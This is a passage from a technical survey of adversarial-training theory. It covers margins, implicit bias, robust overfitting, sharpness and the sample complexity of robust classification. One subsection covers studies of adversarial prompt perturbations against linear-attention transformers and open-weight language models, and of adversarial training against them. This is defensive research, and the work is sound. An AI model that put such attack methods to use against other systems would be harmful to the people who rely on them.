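| (2, 1)/√5 | 0.559 | 0.224 | 0.417 |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Adversarial training drops the second input because the attacker can erase its whole contribution at the first point. With a smaller radius, the input keeps some weight. At ε = 0.1, the closest spot is (0.4, 0.15), so the second weight is 0.375 times the first instead of 0.5 times.

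### Faster progress against ℓ2 attacks

Training against an ℓ2 attack changes how fast a linear model's weight vector w approaches its final direction, but not the direction itself. The attack reduces the margin of every w of length 1 by the same amount, ε, so the direction with the largest ordinary ℓ2 margin also has the largest robust margin.

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, consider the single point (1, 0), labelled +1, with a poor starting direction. Suppose training starts at w = (0, 10) with a step size of 1, and the classifier must withstand ℓ2 changes of size 0.9. Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second weight, because the second input is zero. The first weight therefore has to reach 20.6, which takes about 900 million steps because it grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Adversarial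 training with ε = 0.9 takes 13 steps, because the term ε‖w‖₂ in its loss also shrinks the second weight.

Charles and colleagues state that ordinary training from (0, c) needs at least exp(c/(1 − ε)) steps, but this bound is too high. The first weight has to reach cε/√(1 − ε²), which takes roughly exp(cε/√(1 − ε²)) steps. The number of steps still grows exponentially as ε approaches 1, the largest possible margin.

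Their main theorem covers any separable data and any ε below the largest possible ℓ2 margin, γ. With suitable step sizes, the robust loss after t steps is at most of order (ln t)²/t, and the number of steps needed for a margin of at least ε grows only polynomially as ε approaches γ. The theorem guarantees a margin but does not establish which direction the weights approach. In experiments on two species from the Iris dataset of flower measurements, adversarial training quickly reached a margin equal to the chosen radius, and then the margin grew much more slowly.

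This guarantee depends on using gradient steps. Charles and colleagues also studied a learner that, in each round, may choose any weights that correctly classify all the original examples and all the adversarial examples found so far. Each new adversarial example rules out some bad directions, but the number of bad directions grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. In the worst case, so does the number of rounds in which the learner can keep choosing fragile classifiers.

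Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training can make the direction of the weights converge faster, under an extra condition on the examples closest to the boundary. If the radius is just below γ, by an amount that depends on the planned number of steps T, one minus the cosine of the angle to the best direction shrinks roughly as 1/√T, compared with their rate of 1/ln T for ordinary training. The remaining robust margin is then so small that the weights have to become very long before the loss is small. The part of the weights that points in a wrong direction stays bounded, so it makes up a shrinking share of the total length. Choosing the radius this way requires knowing γ in advance.

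### Large step sizes

Li and colleagues' theorem for ℓ∞ attacks requires step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of inputs grows, which nobody uses in practice. Feng and Paudice (2026) remove this restriction in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. They show that for robustly separable data, gradient descent on the robust logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest robust margin for any constant step size. After t steps, the distance to that direction is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, which improves on the earlier bound of order 1/√(ln t).

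They prove that this rate cannot be improved in general, using the two points from the table above. After the first step both weights stay positive, so the worst-case inputs are always (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), with robust margins w₁/4 and (w₁ + w₂)/4. Each step raises the first weight by an amount roughly proportional to exp(−w₁/4), so it grows like 4 ln t. Only the second point raises the second weight, by an amount roughly proportional to exp(−(w₁ + w₂)/4), so it grows like 4 ln ln t. The ratio of the second weight to the first is therefore about ln ln t / ln t, which is still 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. The slow convergence does little harm in this example, because a ratio of 0.19 already gives a robust margin of 0.246, close to the maximum of 0.25.

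The loss can behave much worse in adversarial training than in ordinary training. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, large steps may make the loss rise and fall at first, but eventually it only falls. If the step size is chosen for the number of steps T, the final loss can be as low as order 1/T², ignoring logarithmic factors. Feng and Paudice prove that ℓ∞ adversarial training has no such guarantee. For any ε between 0 and 2 and any T above 64/ε, there is a dataset on which the robust loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero, but after T steps of training it is still above a positive constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. If training continues forever on that dataset, the loss rises infinitely often.

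The dataset has a single example, labelled +1, with one useful input of size 2 and 16T⁴ tiny inputs of size 1/(4T²). The best direction ignores the tiny inputs, because each is smaller than ε and the attacker can more than cancel it. Gradient descent cannot settle on zero for their weights, because the slope of ε‖w‖₁ is ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. Each step can push a small weight past zero, and a later step pushes it back. Each weight stays small, but the attacker can change all the tiny inputs at once, so the effects add up.

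With large steps, the tiny inputs lower the robust margin more than the useful input raises it. If the step size is η, the useful input adds at most 4ηT to the margin after T steps, while the tiny inputs subtract at least ηεT²/2. This makes the margin negative and raises the loss above its starting value of 0.693. With small steps, the weights on the tiny inputs do less harm, but the weight on the useful input has too little time to grow.

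This is consistent with the convergence of the direction. On any fixed dataset the loss eventually falls as about 1/t, but the dataset in the theorem changes with T, so no single bound covers all datasets. The example is also extreme. For T = 100 it has 1.6 billion inputs, and for small steps the constant in the proof is ln(1 + ε/192), which is about 0.005 when ε = 1.

The theorem covers plain gradient descent, and a different algorithm can avoid the problem. The classification method of Ribeiro and colleagues ends each step with a projection that can set small weights to exactly zero. The standard guarantee for such methods bounds the robust loss on these datasets by a quantity of order (ln k)²/k after k steps, for a fixed ε below 2 and any number of tiny inputs.

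## Do the results on linear training hold for nonlinear networks?

Li and colleagues proved in 2019 that adversarial training drives a linear classifier towards the largest robust margin. They left open what happens in deep linear, nonlinear and very wide networks, and added that the margin of a neural network still lacked a proper definition. Later work dropped the assumptions of the linear theorem one at a time. Training still tends to increase some kind of margin, but the architecture affects which kind, and a large margin does not always make a nonlinear network robust.

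### Linear functions with more than one layer

A deep linear network still computes w·x, where w is the product of the layers' weight matrices, so the exact attack is unchanged. But gradient descent adjusts the individual layers, so it could favour a different w. In *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Lyu and Zhu proved that on linearly separable data, the direction of w converges to the one with the largest ordinary margin.

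This matches the single-layer result for ℓ2 attacks but cannot hold in general for ℓ∞ attacks, because in the earlier example with two points, an ℓ∞ attacker moved the best direction from (2, 1) to (1, 0).

A diagonal linear network also computes w·x, but it builds each weight from two numbers, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small sum of squares over all the numbers it adjusts, which here are the uᵢ and vᵢ. The smallest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² that gives wᵢ = 4 is 4, with uᵢ = 2 and vᵢ = 0, and in general the smallest value is |wᵢ|. Adding these up over all the weights gives the ℓ1 norm of w, so gradient descent favours a small ℓ1 norm, whereas in an ordinary linear model it favours a small ℓ2 norm.

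Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) used this in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* to explain why the same algorithm can produce classifiers that differ in robustness. For a training example (2, 1) with label +1 and an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5, the worst-case input is (1.5, 0.5) when both weights are positive.

| Model | Training | Final direction | ℓ∞ change needed to flip the label |
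|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ordinary | (2, 1) | 1.67 |
| Linear | adversarial | (3, 1) | 1.75 |
| Diagonal | ordinary or adversarial | (1, 0) | 2 |

The attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The diagonal network maximizes the margin among all w with the same ‖w‖₁, so the attack lowers all their margins equally and doesn't change the direction the network learns. The linear model reaches the same direction at larger radii. Once ε reaches 1, the attacker can erase the second input, and both models end at (1, 0). Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the choice of norm makes no difference at the largest radius for which the data are robustly separable.

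Changing the algorithm has the same effect as changing the architecture. Coordinate descent, which at each step updates only the weight with the steepest slope, also leads an ordinary linear model to the robust classifier with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The proof assumes the exponential loss, the exact attack and infinitesimal steps.

In simulations, Tsilivis and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell between the training data and new data. When the inputs and the true weights had few zeros, all the methods did about equally well in ordinary training. In ℓ∞ adversarial training with few examples, the methods' drops in robust accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points, and gradient descent on the linear model did worst. Coordinate descent's preference for a small ℓ1 norm is not always best, though. It gave no advantage when many inputs mattered but each example had only a few nonzero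 inputs.

For diagonal networks, the theorem guarantees only a KKT point, a solution that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum. In the example, the direction (0, 1) also meets them, although changing the input by 1 is enough to flip its label. Gradient descent reaches (0, 1) only if the parameters that make up the first weight start at zero, because their gradients then stay at zero. If they start above zero, the first weight outgrows the second. Tsilivis and colleagues expect that an existing proof technique could rule out poor KKT points for robustly separable data, but they do not prove it.

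### Random features

The next step is to make the score nonlinear in the input while keeping it linear in the trained weights. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) studies regression networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, shifted by a constant. The first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training chooses only the output weights.

The exact worst case of such a network has no simple formula, but the linear formula becomes accurate as the network grows. Let the numbers of inputs d, hidden units N and training examples n grow in proportion. The largest error an ℓ2 attacker can cause is then

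|y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖₂

plus a remainder that tends to zero, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. This is the formula for linear regression with the gradient in place of the weights.

It works because an attack of fixed length can strongly affect only a few units. The squared changes to the units' incoming sums add up to at most a constant times ε², so only a limited number of sums can change by more than some small amount. Any other unit switches only if its sum was already very close to zero. The trained output weights are also spread out enough that these few units barely affect the score.

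The inputs have length about √d, so the attack is small in relative terms, as in the earlier theorems on untrained networks.

Hassani and Javanmard then derive the robust error on new data by solving a min-max problem over five numbers. They prove that, for this purpose, one can replace each hidden unit's output with half its incoming sum plus independent noise of standard deviation 0.30. The nonlinear part of the ReLU therefore affects the robust error only as noise added to a linear model.

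With almost no attack, the error was lowest for infinitely wide networks. With ε = 1 or 2, adding units generally increased the error. For ε of 1 or more, the adversarially trained network did worse at every width studied than a model that always predicts zero, even though setting the output weights to zero was possible in training. Without label noise and with ε up to 0.5, the error was lowest at a finite width with more units than examples. Simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples closely matched the theory.

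The analysis can vary the number of weights independently of the number of inputs, which is impossible in a linear model. But it keeps the hidden units' weights fixed during training, and it assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that the true relation between inputs and labels is linear.

### Very wide networks

All the layers of a very wide network can learn, but each weight barely moves from its random starting value. The network then behaves like its linear approximation in the weights,

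f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting weights, f₀ is the score they give and g(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights at the start. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, explain how this turns training into a kernel method. The kernel is g(x)·g(x′), known as the neural tangent kernel, and in the limit of infinite width it stays constant during training.

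For ordinary training with squared error, starting from a score of zero, the predictions on the training data at time t are

(I − exp(−ηKt))Y

where K is the kernel's matrix of values on the training inputs, Y is the list of true values, I is the identity matrix and η is the step size. Training fits patterns in the data at speeds given by the eigenvalues of K. When ηt = 1, it has fitted a pattern with eigenvalue 10 almost completely but only 9.5% of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.1. By ηt = 50, it has fitted 99.3% of the slower pattern too.

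In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) extended this theory to adversarial training. They proved that a linearised network approximates an adversarially trained wide network well. For squared error, they also derived a closed form for how the linearised network changes during training. After long enough adversarial training, the network becomes the one that ordinary training would have produced.

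A linear model can behave the same way. In the earlier regression on the single example (2, 1) with true value 2, ℓ2 adversarial training returned the weights (0.8, 0.4) for any ε up to 2.24. Ordinary gradient descent started at zero also reaches these weights, because it finds the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

The closed form describes the training but does not give the worst-case input. Ribeiro and colleagues note that finding this input is generally intractable for kernel models, so adversarial training in this setting has to rely on an approximate attack.

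Other results for very wide networks are more favorable or rest on narrower assumptions. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 proof that adversarial training can reach the best robust weights near the starting point if it runs for a suitable time. This is compatible with Fu and Wang's theorem, since training could reach good weights and then move away from them. The 2026 paper also cites an analysis by Hao and Zhang (2024), in which overfitting makes the robust error grow without limit. Hao and Zhang's assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the wide network to a linear model, so their analysis adds little evidence about nonlinear networks.

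The kernel theory also leaves out feature learning, in which the hidden layers adapt to the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that theorems for the kernel regime in general may explain why training converges without explaining how a network learns its features.

### Margins in networks that learn features

The margin theorems cover some networks with feature learning. They apply to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the score by a fixed power of c. A ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous, and with two layers the power is 2. Because scaling up the weights can make the margin arbitrarily large, the theorems use the margin relative to the size of the weights.

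For ordinary training, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) established that the weights tend in direction to a KKT point of the problem

minimise ‖θ‖₂² such that every training example has a margin of at least 1

Lyu and Zhu proved the counterpart for adversarial training, in which the margin is measured at the perturbed examples. Their theorem assumes that the loss on these examples reaches zero and that rescaling the weights doesn't change the perturbations. Exact worst-case inputs meet the second condition because rescaling the weights of a homogeneous network multiplies every score by the same positive number. FGSM and PGD also meet it, so the theorem covers them too.

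With an approximate attack, however, the theorem concerns the margin at the inputs that the attack finds. After catastrophic overfitting, a network has large margins at its FGSM inputs and negative ones elsewhere in the ball. Maximising the margin at the attack's inputs therefore does not guarantee robustness.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022) found in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that, in many cases, the KKT point is not even a local optimum of the margin problem. For a linear classifier the problem is convex, so every KKT point is a global optimum.

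Some later work relaxes other assumptions, but only for ordinary training. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the margin result to nearly homogeneous networks once the loss is small enough. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) shows that in homogeneous networks, as in linear models, the norm a training algorithm uses determines which margin it maximises.

Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether the choice of algorithm affects robustness in real networks. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s in MNIST, using either gradient descent or sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount. In ordinary training the choice made little difference. With ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.2, sign descent's robust accuracy on new digits was 4.11 percentage points higher, although both algorithms reached 100% on the training set. In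 convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better. The choice of algorithm can therefore affect robustness in nonlinear networks, as it does in linear models, but we cannot use linear theory to predict which algorithm will do better.

### Ordinary training can miss robust solutions

In a linear classifier, the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin is also the most robust to ℓ2 attacks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that this does not always hold for two-layer ReLU networks in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They identified datasets on which every KKT point of the margin problem is vulnerable to small ℓ2 perturbations, even though there are robust networks that classify the same data correctly. Training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, therefore leads to a vulnerable network, and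 making the network wider does not prevent this.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose there are n training examples. Example i has the value R in input number i and zero everywhere else, and half the examples have each label. Without added constants, the two-layer network with the largest margin has one unit for each label:

f(x) = (1/R)·[ReLU(sum of the inputs for +1) − ReLU(sum of the inputs for −1)]

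One unit shared by all n/2 positive examples needs weights whose size grows as √(n/2), whereas separate units would need n/2 in the same measure. But a shared unit lets an attacker combine small changes to all n inputs. Lowering each input for +1 by R/n and raising each input for −1 by the same amount brings the score of a positive example to zero. This change has Euclidean length only R/√n.

A more robust network gives each example its own unit, ReLU(xᵢ − R/2), and adds or subtracts that unit's output according to the example's label. No perturbation shorter than R/2 can change how this network classifies a training example. With 100 examples, the network with the largest margin fails at R/10, a fifth of that distance. Allowing added constants in the margin problem changes this fragile solution only slightly when R is much larger than √n.

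The large margin is a property of the weights. It guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary in input space, but that distance may be much shorter than another network could achieve. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* concludes that a large margin and a large distance can even be conflicting goals.

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) summarises a related result that Spencer Frei and others reported in 2023. They studied data in clusters that have little correlation with each other. A two-layer ReLU network trained on such data by gradient flow classifies new data well but fails under small attacks, so poor accuracy on new data does not explain its fragility. A much more robust two-layer network can be constructed by hand.

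These theorems concern ordinary training, and they show that we cannot rely on gradient descent to find robust weights without an attacker, even when such weights exist. If adversarial training with an exact attack brought the loss to zero on the examples above, the network would by definition be correct at every point in every training ball.

### Sharpness during adversarial training

The linear theory also predicts that, with large steps, the loss of an adversarially trained linear model can continue to rise occasionally no matter how long training runs. Feng and Paudice studied a related quantity in real networks. This quantity, called sharpness, is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights.

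If the loss is quadratic with curvature s along some direction, each gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum along that direction by 1 − ηs. When s exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In ordinary training with the full dataset at every step, a network's sharpness (the largest curvature of its loss in any direction) typically rises to about 2/η and then stays close to that value. Jeremy Cohen and others described this "edge of stability" in 2021.

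Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from four classes, using squared error and full-batch gradient descent:

| Network | Structure | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2 hidden layers of 256 units | 854,000 |
| Convolutional | 2 convolutional layers, then a hidden layer of 128 units | 544,000 |
| ResNet | 9 residual blocks | 293,000 |
| Vision transformer | 4 layers, 64 patches per image | 661,000 |

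The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 to 4/255 and ℓ2 radii of 28/255 to 112/255. Under adversarial training, the sharpness first rose as usual, then oscillated with a downward trend and fell well below 2/η. The pattern was the same for both attacks, with 600 or 800 photographs instead of 1,000, and for three of the architectures on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images.

Adversarial training changes the inputs at every step, so the changing loss might have caused the difference in sharpness from ordinary training. To test this, Feng and Paudice added small random perturbations at every step when training the convolutional network. The network's sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so the choice of perturbation matters.

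They also proved that the effect occurs in a model with only two weights, a and b, which predicts b(a + z) from an input z. Its one training example has input 0 and true value 0. Near the minimum, the ordinary loss is a²b²/2, which is zero whenever a or b is zero. With suitable starting weights, gradient descent ends at a point where a = 0 and the sharpness b² is close to 2/η.

An attacker who can shift z by up to ε changes the loss to (|a| + ε)²b²/2, which is zero only when b = 0. The sharpness at b = 0 is (|a| + ε)². Training ends with |a| of order √η or less, so the final sharpness is at most of order η + ε². For η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is of order 0.02, compared with 200 for ordinary training.

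The network experiments measured sharpness with the adversarial inputs held fixed, which is standard because differentiating through the attack takes too much computation. This can understate the curvature of the robust loss. If the perturbation is fixed at the worst one for the current weights, the resulting loss equals the robust loss at those weights and is never above it elsewhere, so where both are smooth the robust loss curves upwards at least as much. The two-weight proof avoids this problem because it uses the robust loss itself.

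The networks' training loss also began to oscillate when the sharpness did, but it kept falling over longer periods. Feng and Paudice proved that training can stall for linear models, using a dataset built for the purpose, but it did not stall in these network experiments. The experiments used small datasets and radii at most half the usual ℓ∞ limit, so they are weak evidence of how full-scale robust training behaves.

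### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, the robust error on new data often falls at first and then rises, while the robust error on the training data continues to fall. Leslie Rice and others drew attention to this pattern, now known as robust overfitting, in 2020. It also occurs in training with PGD, so unlike catastrophic overfitting, it does not depend on the network learning to defeat a weak one-step attack.

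A linear regression with two training examples can show the same pattern. The first input is (1, 0), with true value 1. The second is (0, 0.1), with true value 0, but noise makes its recorded value 0.2. The attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε = 0.05. Gradient descent from zero quickly brings the first weight to about 1 and leaves the second near zero. The second weight then grows slowly to 2, because the exact fit (1, 2) minimises the robust training loss at this radius.

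| Weights | Robust training loss | Robust error on a new example (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), approximately reached early | 0.0325 | 0.0025 |
| (1, 2), reached late | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

The late model still predicts exactly 1 for the unaltered input (1, 0), so ordinary testing on it would not reveal the problem. But the longer weight vector lets the attacker shift the prediction more than twice as far, which multiplies the squared error by five, an increase that stopping early would have avoided.

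Hassani and Javanmard credit a 2021 study of high-dimensional linear models with the first theoretical result on robust overfitting. The study proved that avoiding an exact fit to the training data reduces robust error in both regression and classification. Robust overfitting can therefore occur without a nonlinear network or an inexact attack.

Fu and Wang's theorem offers a different explanation for wide networks, in which the attack shapes the network early in training but its influence fades as training continues. They used their theory to build Adv-NTK, a training method for infinitely wide networks, which gave robustness comparable to that of finite networks on real datasets. This supports the kernel description, but the theorem concerns the limit of very long training with a fixed kernel, so it does not show that fading influence is the main cause in networks whose features keep changing.

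In the sign-descent experiment on the 2-versus-7 task, gradient descent showed robust overfitting and sign descent did not, although both fitted the training data perfectly. An exact fit therefore cannot fully explain robust overfitting. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that an algorithm's implicit bias may take effect late in training and either help or harm robustness.

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, instead trace the problem to the sign function in PGD. When one number in the gradient changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the corresponding step reverses completely, so two almost identical networks can receive quite different training inputs. Their upper bound on the gap between training and test error gets worse as the attack amplifies such differences. The bound only limits how large the gap can be, so it does not prove that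 the sign function causes the rise seen in practice.

### Linear attention as a stand-in for language models

Since 2024, researchers have also used simplified transformers to study the robustness of language models. The transformer receives a prompt containing n solved regression examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input q, and predicts the output for q. Learning from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

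In an ordinary transformer, attention weights pass through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention leaves this step out. With suitable weights, a single layer of linear attention then predicts

(1/n) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·q)

up to a fixed matrix that training can insert between xᵢ and q. This is the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent from zero on the examples in the prompt.

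The prediction is linear in the labels yᵢ, so the worst-case change to the labels alone can be computed exactly. If the prompt has 20 examples and xᵢ·q = 2 for one of them, raising that example's label by 10 raises the prediction by 1. An attacker who can change labels by any amount can produce any prediction. If the attacker can change both inputs and labels, the prediction contains products of the changes, and the dual-norm formula no longer applies.

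Usman Anwar and others proved in 2024 that changing a single example in the prompt is enough to make a one-layer linear transformer output any chosen value. Attacks designed for this model did not transfer to larger transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, that were trained on the same regression tasks, which use numbers rather than text. Gradient-based attacks did succeed against the larger transformers, and adversarial training made them more robust.

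In 2025 Shaopeng Fu and others connected the simplified model to real language models. They studied linear transformers that are adversarially trained on prompts with M₁ perturbed examples and then attacked with M₂ perturbed examples. Their bound on the robust error contains a term proportional to

√M₂ / M₁

If the attacker uses four times as many perturbed examples, training with twice as many keeps this term the same. The number of perturbed examples stands in for the length of adversarial text added to a prompt. The paper tests the prediction by adversarially training several open-weight language models. Attacks succeeded more often when the ratio was higher, and training on short adversarial texts also protected against longer ones.

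The experiments support the practical conclusion better than they support the exact formula. Many theories predict that longer attacks succeed more often and that training on longer ones helps, so a correlation with the ratio is only weak evidence for the square root in the formula. The theorem concerns numerical regression examples, whereas someone attacking a language model chooses words. The bound also has not been proved for models with softmax attention or many layers.

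## Does learning a robust classifier take more data?

An adversarially trained network can be much more robust on its training data than on new data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it resisted PGD on almost every training photograph. On new photographs, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under PGD, which matched the best published robust accuracy at the time. They suspected that the dataset was large enough for ordinary learning but too small for robust learning. To test this, they studied two simple kinds of data for which they could calculate how many examples a learner needs.

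### Two Gaussian clouds

In the first model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is yθ plus noise. The vector θ is fixed but unknown to the learner, and the noise in each of the d coordinates of x is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The data form two round clouds centred at θ and −θ.

For a linear classifier with weights w and no constant, the margin y(w·x) has a normal distribution with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. An ℓ∞ attacker lowers every margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. The robust error, which is the probability that the lowered margin is negative, is therefore

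Φ((ε‖w‖₁ − w·θ) / (σ‖w‖₂))

where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for randomised smoothing. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard error.

A simple way to learn w from n examples is to multiply each input by its label and average the results. Each weight then equals the matching entry of θ plus noise of standard deviation σ/√n. Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25. With one example, w·θ is about 10,000 and ‖w‖₂ is about 510, so the standard error is Φ(−3.92), or 0.004%. But ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700, so the attacker can lower the margin by about 10,170, slightly more than its mean of about 10,000.

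| Examples | ‖w‖₁ | Drop in margin | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,700 | 10,170 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 2 | 29,300 | 7,330 | below 0.00001% | 7% |
| 3 | 24,400 | 6,100 | below 0.00001% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 21,500 | 5,380 | below 0.00001% | 0.03% |

These are typical values. With a single example, luck in the draw moves the robust error between about 45% and 60%.

The noise in the weights mostly cancels in w·θ, because positive and negative errors offset each other, but not in ‖w‖₁, which sums absolute values. A classifier can therefore be very accurate even when most of ‖w‖₁ comes from noise, which an attacker can exploit.

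The same reasoning shows how the number of examples needed grows with the dimension d. With one example and a large σ, the standard error is about Φ(−√d/σ²), which is small when σ² is at most a modest fraction of √d. With n examples, when noise dominates the weights, their average absolute value is about 0.8σ/√n. The attacker cancels the mean margin if ε times this value exceeds 1, so the learner needs more than about 0.64ε²σ² examples. If σ² grows in proportion to √d, one example is still enough for standard accuracy, but robustness takes a number proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging this many examples reduces the robust error to 1% for any ε up to 1/4. When ε is below d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough for robustness too.

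### A lower bound for every algorithm

Averaging might simply be a wasteful way to learn, and a nonlinear classifier might need fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues rule out any large saving. They draw the entries of θ from a standard normal distribution and let σ be a constant times d^(1/4). If the number of examples is at most a constant times

ε²√d / log d

then the expected robust error of any learning algorithm is at least (1 − 1/d)/2. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a robust error of one half, so learning from so few examples is almost useless. The bound covers deep networks and algorithms with unlimited computing power. Together with the result for averaging, it shows that robust learning needs more data than standard learning by a factor of about √d, up to a logarithm.

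In the proof, the learner's best estimate of θ after seeing the examples is a vector m, the label-weighted average of those examples shrunk towards zero. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs labelled +1 come from a Gaussian cloud centred at m, and those labelled −1 from an identical cloud centred at −m. If no entry of m is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every input labelled +1 and add m to every input labelled −1. Both clouds are then centred at zero, and no classifier can tell them apart. The same two perturbations work on every input and against every learning algorithm, much as an adversarial example for one deep network often fools another.

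The bound is of little use for the example with 10,000 inputs, because after one training example the largest entry of m is already about 0.8, but it matters in higher dimensions. With 100 million inputs, σ = 50 and ε = 0.25, one example still gives a standard error of about 0.003%. Schmidt and colleagues' formula shows that no algorithm can have an expected robust error below 48% with four examples. Averaging needs just over 100 examples to get its robust error below 50%, so a better algorithm could still need far fewer examples than averaging does.

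The theorem also assumes that the learner knows nothing about θ in advance. If the learner knew that all the entries of θ were equal, it would only have to learn their sign, and one example would be enough. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may be easier because a network's architecture can build in knowledge about images, and because real images may contain less noise than the model assumes.

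### Binary features

In the second model, every input number and every entry of the vector θ is +1 or −1. Each input number equals the matching entry of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ and its opposite otherwise. A small τ means each number is only weakly related to the label. Schmidt and colleagues take τ of order d^(−1/4), which again makes one example enough for standard accuracy.

When d = 10,000, τ = 0.1, and the weights are the single training example multiplied by its label, the margin of a new input has a mean of about 400 and a standard deviation of about 98. The classifier therefore gets about 0.002% of unperturbed inputs wrong. Every weight has size 1, so an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can lower the margin by 10,000ε. At ε = 0.04 the drop is 400, and the classifier fails on half of all inputs.

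More data can make a linear classifier robust only if ε is small enough. Even with weights exactly equal to θ, the mean margin is 2,000, and an attack with ε = 0.2 reduces it to zero. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier has a small robust error when ε exceeds 3τ. Below that limit, a linear learner still does little better than chance if it has fewer examples than a constant times ε²d/log d. The largest ε a linear classifier can withstand is of order d^(−1/4), and at that ε the threshold is again about √d examples.

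One nonlinear step removes the need for extra examples. Before applying the weights, the classifier replaces every non-negative number in the input with +1 and every negative number with −1. For any ε below 1, a perturbation cannot change the sign of a +1 or −1, so this thresholding restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has a robust error of 0.002%, the same as its standard error. Studying only linear classifiers would therefore give the false impression that robustness requires more examples on these data.

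Whether thresholding helps in practice depends on the data. MNIST resembles the binary model because its pixels are nearly black and white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed units per pixel, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). The first outputs zero for a blank pixel even if the attacker changes it by up to ε. The new network needed far fewer training images to become robust, and at ε = 0.1 the fixed layer alone gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

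Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on different-sized subsets of the training data. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images and where standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

### Unlabelled data

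The extra examples do not all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, start from a simple observation. If some perturbation of an input causes an error, then either the classifier was already wrong on the unaltered input or the perturbation changed its prediction. Therefore

robust error ≤ standard error + share of inputs whose prediction some perturbation can change

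Measuring the last term takes no labels, so a learner can reduce it with unlabelled data. The inequality holds for any classifier, including a deep network.

In the Gaussian model, Zhai and colleagues prove that only one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to d are enough for a robust error of at most 1% for any ε up to 1/2. Their method first finds the direction in which the unlabelled data are most spread out. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the average squared distance from the origin is 10,025 along θ and 25 along any perpendicular direction, so θ is easy to identify. The labelled example then determines which end of this line corresponds to the label +1. This method requires more examples in total than learning from labelled data alone, since d is much larger than √d, but unlabelled examples are often easy to get.

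### When more data widen a gap

Robust classifiers are often less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that more training data can widen this gap. Their proof assumes Gaussian data and the loss −y(w·x), with every weight limited to a fixed range.

Suppose the input is a single number with mean 1 for the label +1, mean −1 for the label −1 and standard deviation 2, and the classifier has one weight w between −1 and 1. If m is the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, the ordinary training loss is −wm, which is smallest when w is +1 or −1, whichever has the same sign as m. The robust training loss is −wm + ε|w|. Minimizing it gives the same w when |m| is larger than ε, but w = 0 when |m| is smaller. The table gives the expected difference between the two classifiers' losses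 on new, unaltered inputs.

| Training examples | Gap at ε = 0.8 | Gap at ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
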